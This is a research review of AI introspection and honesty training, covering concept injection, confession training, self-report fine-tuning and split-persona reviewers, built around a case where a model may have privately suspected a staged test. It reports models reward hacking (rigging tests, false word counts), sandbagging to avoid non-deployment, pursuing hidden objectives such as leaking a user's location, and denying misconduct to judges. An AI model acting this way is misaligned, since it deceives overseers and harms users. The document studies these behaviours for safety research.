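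These figures suggest that a model's denial is only weak evidence that a state is absent. Suppose that a state is present in 100 of 200 cases, and that the model reports it in 20% of those and otherwise says no. The model will give 80 mistaken denials and 100 correct ones, so a denial lowers the chance that the state is present only from 50% to 80/180, or about 44%. A "yes" that names the right concept is much stronger evidence, because false alarms are so rare. In some of the failures, the model may have detected the state but named the wrong concept, in which case a denial is slightly stronger evidence than this estimate implies. But 20% is the result under the best conditions, with a prompt that told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials looked like introspection.

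### What a "yes" might mean

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Smaller open models have done worse on this check. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) attributes Llama-3.1-8B's apparent success on yes-or-no detection to a general shift towards "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* repeats the experiment on 14 open-weight models, compares the shift on the introspection question with the shift on irrelevant factual questions, and concludes that these models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

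Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a search across layers and injection strengths that found no case meeting Lindsey's criteria. With strong enough injections, the model reliably named the concept, but the rest of its text was nonsense.

A model may also detect that something has happened without being able to tell what. According to the review of earlier work in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), models are far better at detection than at identification. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines what models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, every trial is either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the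 model towards a concept but the activations are left unaltered. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even after explicit instructions on how to tell the two apart.

Singh and colleagues think real introspection requires the model to represent its own state as a state. They compare a model's detection of changes to its activations to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds a threshold, which could be accurate without any self-monitoring. For honesty training, this would not matter much if the model detected the right things, since a developer only needs reliable reports. But suspicion of a test is an ordinary response to suspicious emails, so a model that only detects unusual activations might never report it.

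There is some evidence that the components that detect anomalies do more than flag them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that they also help a trained model report signals that arise from its own processing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed and varied where in the text the hidden state was altered. It found that, before answering, the model processes information about the alteration and regulates whether to express it. If the same holds for a suspicion, a model could detect the suspicion and still answer no because of how it regulates the answer.

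Singh and colleagues also re-examined *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, where models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. The original researchers fitted a probe to a model's activations as it read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", some of which described ethical violations. They sorted the sentences into two groups by the probe's score, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but the labels mostly follow whether the sentence describes something wrong, which can be determined from the sentence alone. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to fit the probe, the probe's score no longer tracked ethics, and the model's accuracy dropped to nearly what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

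For other labels, taken from the main direction in which the activations vary, a simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of the input words did at least as well as the model. The same happened in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs, where the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict how strong each belief was in its activations, on a three-level scale. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time about the memorised fact and 54% about the contradicting claim. A classifier given only the two conflicting words, such as "Paris" and "Rome", scored 49% and 57%.

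These controls remove the evidence for self-knowledge in those experiments, but they don't prove that the models lack it. An arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples, even for a system with some access to its activations. The practical lesson for developers is to compare a model's self-reports with the guesses of an outsider who has read the same text.

### Denials that come from training

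A model that has learned to present itself as a machine without thoughts may also answer no out of habit, whatever its activations contain. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models and examined the relation between accurate answers and denials of mental states that stem from a model's identity as an AI. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that explanations without introspection can account for much of the apparent success of open-weight models. The leading companies' own models are the most plausible candidates for introspection, but outsiders can't run these experiments on them, so Shiller leaves it to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

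Models' habit of disclaiming inner states depends partly on formatting. A chat template is the set of markers that identify the user's words and the start of the model's reply. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight open models with and without the template. With it, they produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer statements beginning "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controls this voice, and adding it without the template brought the disclaimers back. A question about whether a model "suspected" something invites such a disclaimer, but the template has no bearing on whether the suspicion occurred.

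Making a model more willing to answer doesn't necessarily make its answers better. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were unwilling to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. But some of those variants also claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. Models trained only on raw text raised many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. One effect of later training may be to change how much evidence it takes for a model to report an injected thought.

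*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports that an open-weight model, asked plainly whether it detected an injection, almost always said no, even though the injection had made "yes" slightly more probable. The shift became much larger when the prompt included helpful information about introspection, but also when it included vague or technically wrong text, such as poetic passages about resonance and echoes. The probabilities behind the answer evidently contain information that the answer leaves out, but a developer who tried different prompts could probably find one that produced the answer they wanted.

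A model trained to deny something is not necessarily lying when it denies it. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) asked several open-weight models whether they were sentient. The models said no, and classifiers meant to detect what they believed gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. Within the Qwen family, larger models denied sentience more confidently than smaller ones.

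The experiment closest to the Kyle case is in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), where researchers injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet even when asked while the state was present, the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. The model was capable of naming the state, since it did so without error after training. In this case the readout was right and the model's report was wrong, but nothing indicates an intent to deceive. The experiment can't settle how a developer should label a sincere but mistaken denial.

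### Describing a habit and having it

Self-reports can also differ from behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this by steering four open models of seven or eight billion parameters towards or away from risk. Steering adds a vector to the activations, much as concept injection does. Each model filled in two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks. Separately, it played a card game and a balloon-pumping game. In both, the player gains more by continuing but may lose everything, either by turning over one card too many or by bursting the balloon. The study counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

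Vectors built from descriptions of personality, such as a person who seeks thrills, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but changed self-reports only weakly. Vectors built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" changed both, though much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity. When the researchers removed those cues, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

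Kocielnik and colleagues then combined one vector that changed self-reports with one that changed behaviour. They report on their project page that self-reports matched behaviour in 91% of cases when both vectors were set in the same direction. When they reversed the self-report vector, the model described itself as cautious while gambling, or the opposite, in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Honesty training that rewards only the wording of a self-report could presumably improve how a model describes itself without changing its conduct.

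These were small models, and questions about general character are harder to answer than questions about one event. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) got better results from 11 frontier models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. When the models stated their intentions about a specific behaviour in the same conversation as the task, their statements matched their conduct about as well as people's do. Broad personality questions did not produce this match. When the statement and the task were in separate conversations, the match held only for behaviours that didn't depend on the immediate prompt. A developer should therefore ask a specific question about Kyle in the original conversation. Even then, agreement may partly reflect the model staying consistent with what it has already said.

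### Training a model to explain itself

In the pain experiment, training gave the model a reporting ability that questioning alone could not bring out. Whether this works more generally depends partly on whether a model can use information about its own computation that an outsider can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Barez and colleagues call the idea that it can the privileged access hypothesis. Song, Lederman and colleagues turn this idea into a strict test in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a model as introspecting only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The answers could look like self-knowledge, but the models were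 no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis after training. They used interpretability procedures to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target model:

- What kind of text activates a given direction in its activations?
- How does its output change if a researcher replaces an activation with one from another prompt, for instance putting part of "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of"?
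- How does its answer change if part of the input, such as a hint, is missing?

Each answer then became a label for supervised fine-tuning of an explainer model, which was a copy of the target in some runs and a different model in others.

For the first kind of question, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B and the directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Li and colleagues treated existing descriptions of these directions as the correct answers and held out 1,550 directions for testing. They also tested the explainers on whole activations and on the difference between two activations, neither of which had appeared in training. The table's first column gives a judge model's rating of how well the explanation matched the existing description. The other two columns measure how well the explanation predicted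 where the direction would be active. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out directions | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
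| Llama-3.1-70B, no alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Training clearly helped, and the copy of the target beat both Qwen and a Llama model almost nine times its size. It also needed only 0.8% as many examples to match the method of copying the nearest description. But two models closely related to the target did about as well as the target itself on held-out directions, and the large model improved a good deal after a translation was trained between its activations and the target's. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from having activations in a similar format, which is a modest kind of self-knowledge.

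In this task the researchers also give the explainer the activation as part of its input. The explainer therefore works like the activation decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make from copies of Claude, and its success doesn't show that a model can find the relevant state without help. The third kind of question is closer to an ordinary self-report, and Li and colleagues again found that models explained themselves better than other models explained them. This may be because a model can work out what it would do by partly doing it. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation for an earlier result by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models with the same information.

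A model trained on labels from a tool can also learn to give the right answer without basing it on the internal state it is supposed to report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* calls this a causal bypass. The researchers trained a model to report signals in its activations, in a setting where they could check what its answers depended on. After plain supervised fine-tuning, the answers didn't depend on the signal in the intended way. Suppose a developer uses a decoder to label many staged episodes, and the ones marked "suspected a test" tend to contain implausibly convenient emails. The model could learn to say "yes, I suspected a test" whenever the emails look convenient. Its answers would then match the decoder's labels on similar episodes without reporting anything about its internal state.

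The remedy in that study is to alter the signal during training, so that the model can't succeed by ignoring it. Models trained this way could also report signals at new token positions, and with more training data they could handle signals in several places. But a developer has to know which signal to alter, and if the signal is the model's suspicion that it is being tested, finding it again requires trusting a readout.

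### When the labels describe an older model

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether explanations go out of date when training changes the model but the labels stay fixed. In the main example, Qwen3-8B answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. The researchers remove the hint, check whether the answer changes, and train the model to predict, when asked, whether it would change. They add a KL penalty to limit changes in the model's behaviour.

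Training still changes the model's behaviour a little. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the correct explanation was that its answer would change. After training, the model answers B both times. None of the training labels described the new behaviour, so a model that had memorised them would still explain that its answer would change. On test questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for a task about flattering users in moral judgments and 63% for one about refusing requests.

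The effect depended on the penalty, and a penalty weight of about 0.005 was enough to produce it. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old model better than the new one. Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between pairs of prompts and measured how each swap changed the answer and the explanation. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. The model trained with the penalty seems to use much of the same computation for answering and for predicting its answer.

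Guo and colleagues think the labels have to remain broadly compatible with the model's current behaviour throughout training. Labels that are partly wrong, or that come from a similar model in another family, could work. When they trained the model on other material that changed its behaviour, its explanations changed too. One of their checks, on the learning rate, went against the proposed compatibility condition, so the cause isn't settled.

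MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues more generally that training models to explain themselves should make them more predictable and easier to control, though it describes the research as early. The coupling result makes fixed labels look less dangerous, at least for explanations of behaviour. But the researchers could check what each explanation in the study described by running the model again. It is unclear whether a model taught to report a decoded suspicion would stop reporting it once the suspicion no longer occurred.

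### Three questions about Kyle

A researcher could ask the model whether it opened the email about the affair. The model can answer by rereading the transcript, and anyone else can check the answer there. Rereading a transcript isn't introspection by Lindsey's definition, but the resulting report is useful, and confession training, which teaches a model to admit misconduct, can draw on the same kind of record. A model may still lie about what it did, but a false answer is unlikely to come from a lack of information.

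A harder question for the model is whether it would have acted differently if the emails had looked more realistic. Results from Li and colleagues and from Guo and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to answer such questions, but the lower figure for refusals, where the behaviour is a whole written reply rather than a single letter, suggests that it would do less well on a long episode with many steps. The researcher can at least make the emails more realistic and run the episode again.

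A model may not be able to report whether it suspected a test, because the answer has to come from an internal state that it never put into text. But that state can still be accessible. When a model processes a later question, each layer can draw on what the same layer received at earlier tokens, so a suspicion that formed two-thirds of the way through the network is available to the layers after that. Lindsey showed that models sometimes use earlier states. He forced a model to answer "bread" in response to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model said that the answer was an accident. When Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the forced answer, the model more often said that it had meant it. Injecting the concept only at the later question did not have a similar effect, so the model was drawing on its earlier state.

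The model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that people also give plausible but invented accounts of their own mental processes, and can fail to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of a choice they made. If the model in the Kyle case had said yes, its account of when the suspicion arose and what prompted it would need separate evidence.

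## Training a model to report honestly

A developer can train a model's self-reports without any tool that reads its activations. The developer asks the model about its own conduct, a judge grades the report, and training reinforces the reports that the judge finds honest. This works fairly well for conduct that leaves traces in the text, but the Kyle question is about something that left none.

### A separate reward for confessing

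OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user, and a system message then asks it for a confession about that answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well the confession covers the uncertainties.

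The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and it doesn't affect the answer's reward, which depends on correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on. If a model cheats on a programming task and then admits it, the model keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who developed the method at OpenAI, compare this to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to turn itself in.

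Taking away the reward for cheating when a model confesses would give it a reason to hide the cheating. Suppose an honest confession earned one point but made the model lose the one point it had gained by cheating. The model would end up with one point if it confessed, but two if it denied cheating and fooled the judge. Separate rewards remove that reason to hide the cheating, but they also mean that confessions don't stop the misconduct, as OpenAI acknowledges.

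The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule. This matters because developers who already knew could penalise the violation directly and wouldn't need a confession. It also means Barak and colleagues don't have to build traps with known answers. They can ask for confessions throughout ordinary reinforcement learning and increase confession training as the rest of training grows.

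On tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke the rules and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, including those that followed the rules. If the model had misbehaved in a quarter of the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 18% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

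### When admitting is the easier answer

A model in reinforcement learning tends to find the weaknesses of whatever grades it, so it might be expected to learn to fool the confession judge too. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because telling the truth is easier than constructing a good lie. Suppose that the judge gives 1 for a confession it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Let p be the chance that a model that has cheated can produce an honest confession that the judge accepts, and let q be the chance that a false confession gets through. Honesty earns more on average when

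p > q.

In their example, a model faces a hard programming problem, with a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose the confession judge is just as easy to trick (q = 0.5). The model usually can't solve the problem, but it can easily show how it rigged the tests. If the judge accepts that account more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing than by trying to trick the judge, even though the judge is poor.

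The argument relies on the model having evidence to offer. A model that cheated on purpose can point to the line of code where it cheated, so the judge has to check one specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. This is easier when the cheating is more blatant. But p and q depend on the judge and the kind of question, and p is not guaranteed to be larger. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a related problem, in which rewards based on checkable results teach a model to make claims it can't support. It offers a way to predict this before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school mathematics, so it is unclear whether the predicted threshold holds for larger models or open-ended work.

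OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately using a weak judge, one that was bad at counting, for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write a text in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a chef's letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge often accepted these counts. As training went on, the judge missed a growing share of the answers that broke the rule. Over the same period, the confessions for answers with wrong word counts reported the error more and more often, eventually nearly 100% of the time.

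This is the best evidence for the inequality, because the same weak judge produced opposite results in the two outputs. It is also a very favourable case. Once a confession says that the first sentence doesn't have 12 words, even a judge that counts badly can check that one sentence without any outside information.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was generally more likely to name the bad behaviour and admit that it had failed an objective because of it. However, full confessions became less common in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer wrongly. The researchers read the failed confessions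 and found that the model mostly admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

They describe these as borderline cases, and a single test can't show much. Still, the missing part was the motive. A judge can check a wrong answer against the transcript but can check a motive only if the model wrote it down.

A fixed report form can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model may answer every question honestly without mentioning such a problem, whereas its written reasoning might reveal it. In an early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, but many of those tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to report.

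### From factual mistakes to secret objectives

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train confessions, with relatively little computation and data. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) instead used a supervised method they call self-report fine-tuning, and got striking results from 770 short examples. They used each of 385 high-school questions twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In the first version, the assistant answers correctly, the user asks whether that response was true, and the assistant says yes. In the second, the assistant gives the wrong answer and says no when asked the same question. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

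The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a system prompt that set a secret objective and told the model to keep it confidential. In one task, the model arranged travel for a conference and had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip and had to share the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a secret objective.

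They scored the answers with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of secret objectives that the model admitted to and P is the share of its admissions that were correct. GPT-4.1 scored 0, because it always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of the control cases. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none before. The model was just as willing to carry out the secret objective as before. It had only become more willing to talk about it.

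That is a long way for honesty to spread from high-school facts, but the secret objective was in the system prompt, so the model could find it by rereading. Li, Phuong and Tan also tested a variant in which the original GPT-4.1 did the tasks and the fine-tuned model then answered the questions about its transcripts. Detection fell only slightly, although the model recovered fewer details. So most of the detection doesn't seem to require the same model to do the task and answer the questions. Disobedience could also explain some of the effect, since confessing meant breaking an instruction. When system and user instructions conflicted, the fine-tuned model followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers think disobedience contributed but wasn't the main cause.

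Their most useful result for choosing labels comes from very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer. One training set used labels based on the truth, so the assistant disowned the wrong answer it believed and stood by the right answer it didn't believe. The other used labels based on the model's belief. Training on the true labels mostly removed the effect on secret objectives, while training on the belief labels restored much of it. A model apparently learns little about honesty from being trained to say true things it doesn't believe. If the model in the Kyle case sincerely believes that it suspected nothing, a label of "yes, I suspected a test" might fail in the same way, even if the decoder was right.

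The method also teaches the model to give wrong answers. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested it on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right. The model got 43% of them wrong after training with the original recipe, and 48% with the researchers' own version. Replacing the wrong answers supplied from outside with mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes anyway cut the errors to 11%, close to the untrained model's level, but the honesty then generalized much less.

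In one test, the prompt told the model to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. The version trained on supplied errors disowned wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than right ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, about the same as without training. Chaurasia and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for why the two versions differ. Their results were nearly the same for mistakes the model made only occasionally and ones it made most of the time, which counts against the idea that the model believes its own mistakes and so learns nothing about admitting a lie by admitting them. All of their results come from one model. For now, they consider the original training method suitable for a copy of the model used only for auditing, but not for a model that people will use.

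### Whether there was a lie to correct

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that such training makes a model more honest elsewhere only if the model would have lied in the training examples. If a model already says that elephants are larger than mice, training it to say so won't make it more honest about anything else.

The experiments of Li, Phuong and Tan fit this condition well. Before any of this training, GPT-4.1 was right 99% of the time about whether its previous answer was true. Training it to give some wrong answers, without training it to admit them, reduced this to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. So training on wrong answers made the model less honest about its answers, which training on admissions could then correct. When the researchers put the wrong answers in the prompt and trained only the admissions, detection of secret objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and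 the model revealed no details on any of them.

Marks's group at Anthropic has shown that honesty training can generalize when the model actually lies. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared a range of methods on models that behave dishonestly. Fine-tuning on honest self-reports, written as ordinary chat replies, raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data. In three of those settings, the researchers had trained the model to lie about something that the honesty training never mentioned. The improvement is large, but the models still failed to answer honestly almost half the time.

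Confessions are also supposed to work in a second way, by giving the model a separate channel that training never pushes towards dishonesty. In this channel, the model should ideally know everything it knows when it answers the user, but not carry over its habit of hiding things. Written reasoning is a partial precedent, since models sometimes openly plan to cheat there and then conceal the cheating in their answers. Wang and colleagues tried to create such a channel by training a model to write only honest text inside a marked block. They gave the block its own writing style, and in another attempt they trained the model to lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions that it answered honestly inside the block. None of this worked better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking it to use the block. The block often contained the same lies as the ordinary answers.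 Marks still thinks that a separate channel should be possible but no longer expects it to be easy.

This led Marks to doubt that OpenAI's confession training had made its model more honest. The training environments didn't push the model towards lying in its confessions, and GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well from the start. OpenAI's researchers had looked for confessions that deliberately left something out and found none, either before or after training. Marks concluded that the training had probably made the confessions more thorough, which is useful but isn't the same as making them more honest.

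Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI accepted much of this. Barak agreed that they had chosen the tests to provoke misconduct, not dishonest confessions. But Wu didn't think the model had just learned what the judge scores highly. During training, the judge was asked in general terms how accurate a report was, while in the tests a differently prompted judge looked for one specific kind of misbehaviour. Wu acknowledged that longer reports might make a judge answer yes more often, and on some tests the model had become slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done. Barak thought the results were some reason for optimism about a separate channel. He preferred to test it by scaling up the training rather than by teaching a model to lie in its confessions and then correcting it.

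Wu considered the word-count experiment stronger evidence because the model learned to give false word counts without being taught to deceive, and many real training environments could lead to the same thing. OpenAI hadn't run the same training without a reward for confessions, and Marks and Barak disagreed about what would happen if it did. Marks expected that confessions wouldn't get worse and might improve as the model became more familiar with its own trick. Barak expected no change. If confessions improved as much without the reward, the experiment would provide little evidence about confession training. If they didn't change, the reward would explain the improvement, but the model might have learned to check its work more carefully rather than to stop lying. Those two explanations are hard to tell apart for word counts.

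A fairer test of honesty training would use models that learned to make false claims during ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese open-weight models, which often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. On 90 questions about such subjects, fine-tuning with examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, adapted from Wang and colleagues, was among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers, though no method removed all the false ones.

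When asked to classify its own answers as true or false, a censored model did almost as well as an uncensored model. This supports Marks's distinction between a dishonest answer and a dishonest report about it. These models could still identify their false statements to the user as false when asked, so confession training might have had little dishonesty to correct in their reports.

A model can improve on such questions for reasons other than the honest content of its training data. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, had a model reason about the gender of blog authors, then fine-tuned one version on reasoning that reached the correct answer and another on reasoning that reached the wrong one. On the same 90 censorship questions, both versions repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original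 model. Training on persuasive but wrong answers, where a probe could usually recover the right answer from the activations, made the model only slightly more dishonest elsewhere. A developer whose model becomes franker after honesty training should repeat the training with the labels reversed to see how much of the change depends on them.

### A second persona for reviewing answers

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) separate the answer from the report more completely. They train an "honest persona" into a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can switch on and off. The model answers the user with the adapter off, so training the persona can't change how the model treats users. The developer then switches the adapter on and inserts an instruction to review the answer, and the persona writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

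The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce the training reviews. Claude wrote tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault. If the task was to comment on an essay, for instance, the second prompt might include an instruction to avoid upsetting the author. The model under study responded to the task, and Claude reviewed the response knowing which prompt had been used. Dietz and colleagues argue that if someone who had seen only the response could have written the same review, the easiest thing for the persona to learn would be to imitate an outside reviewer, and it would not need its own knowledge.

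They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in reward models and to deny doing so. Because the biases were fictional, an outsider would have little reason to see anything wrong with an answer that exploited one. The table shows how often each reviewer flagged the answers that exploited a bias and cleared the ones that didn't. In the masked versions, the adapter is off while the network processes the conversation and on only for the review.

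| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself, no persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Persona, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Persona, trained on the model's own answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked persona, ordinary Llama's answers | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
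| Masked persona, the model's own answers | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.6% on the exploiting answers, and from 50.0% to 96.0% overall. The researchers' summary mixes these two measures when it compares 96% with almost none. The improvement is very large either way, and the persona trained on the model's own answers had seen no examples of reward hacking. Ordinary Llama flagged almost half of the exploiting answers from the text alone, and might have flagged more if it had been trained as a reviewer. The written reviews are more convincing than the scores, because the persona often named the fictional bias it had exploited, such as a supposed preference for mentioning the populations of countries.

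The persona can evidently reveal something that the model had learned to deny. But knowledge of the biases is stored in the weights, and the persona could sometimes list them even in an empty conversation. A suspicion that arises partway through one episode isn't stored in the weights. The masked versions leave the activations behind the original answer unchanged, and they were less accurate overall. In the more accurate versions, the adapter is on while the network rereads the whole conversation, which changes those activations. The high scores therefore don't show that the persona can look back at such a suspicion.

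The method was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless the training data included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent an invented number as false when it writes it, in which case the persona would have nothing to reveal. The method generalised well to other subjects. With Qwen3-14B, it was right 90.6% of the time on topics left out of training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes.

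### Denials that text can't contradict

The point that Dietz and colleagues make about outside reviewers applies to any judge that works only from text. In the Kyle episode, the model's written reasoning never mentions a test. If the model says in its confession that it suspected nothing, the judge might accept the denial 90% of the time because it fits the transcript. If the model admits to a suspicion, nothing in the transcript supports the admission, and the judge might accept it only 60% of the time. In the earlier notation, p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, so a model that did suspect a test gets more reward by denying it. With a judge that prefers admissions, the numbers could be reversed, and a model that suspected nothing would get more reward by claiming that it had suspected a test. When the text of two episodes is the same, the judge gives the same reward whether or not the model suspected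 a test.

A better judge might notice smaller clues, such as odd caution in the model's replies to the company's emails. But Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that detectors trained on open models' lies were hardly better than untrained, prompted detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Larger models prompted without training often did better than the trained detectors. Some suspicions may also leave no clue in the text.

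The remaining hope is that a model trained to be honest about things a judge can check will also be honest about things the judge can't. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model has the same weights as the model that answered and can draw on the same activations, including reasoning it never wrote down. They haven't yet tested whether this makes its confessions more accurate than confessions about another model's transcripts. Even if it does, and the model can put its internal states into words, which the injection experiments give reason to doubt, a text judge couldn't confirm that the honesty had carried over. The judge would give a sincere denial and a convincing false one the same grade, and if the denial was false, training would make the model more likely to repeat it.

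## Choosing a label when the denial and the readout disagree

A developer grading a denial that the transcript can't contradict needs other evidence. In the Kyle case, the decoded text provides some because it mentions a constructed scenario. Suppose the developer hasn't yet trained the model on either the denial or the decoded text, so the model has had no chance to adapt to the labels. Whether to reward the denial or an admission then depends on why the denial and the decoded text conflict.

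### Four explanations

The model may be lying, meaning that it noticed the emails looked staged, still has that information when the researcher asks, and says no anyway. Proving this is hard, because a model may also deny things by reflex, and the two kinds of denial can look the same in a transcript. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The owner thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell is to see whether the dog stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical.

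The model may instead be sincere but unable to recover its earlier state. It might be repeating the kind of denial that Shiller traces to a model's identity as an AI, or its beliefs might have changed since the episode. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. By contrast, when Gemini was playing characters from the MASK benchmark, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. A model that contradicts something it said in another context is therefore not necessarily lying.

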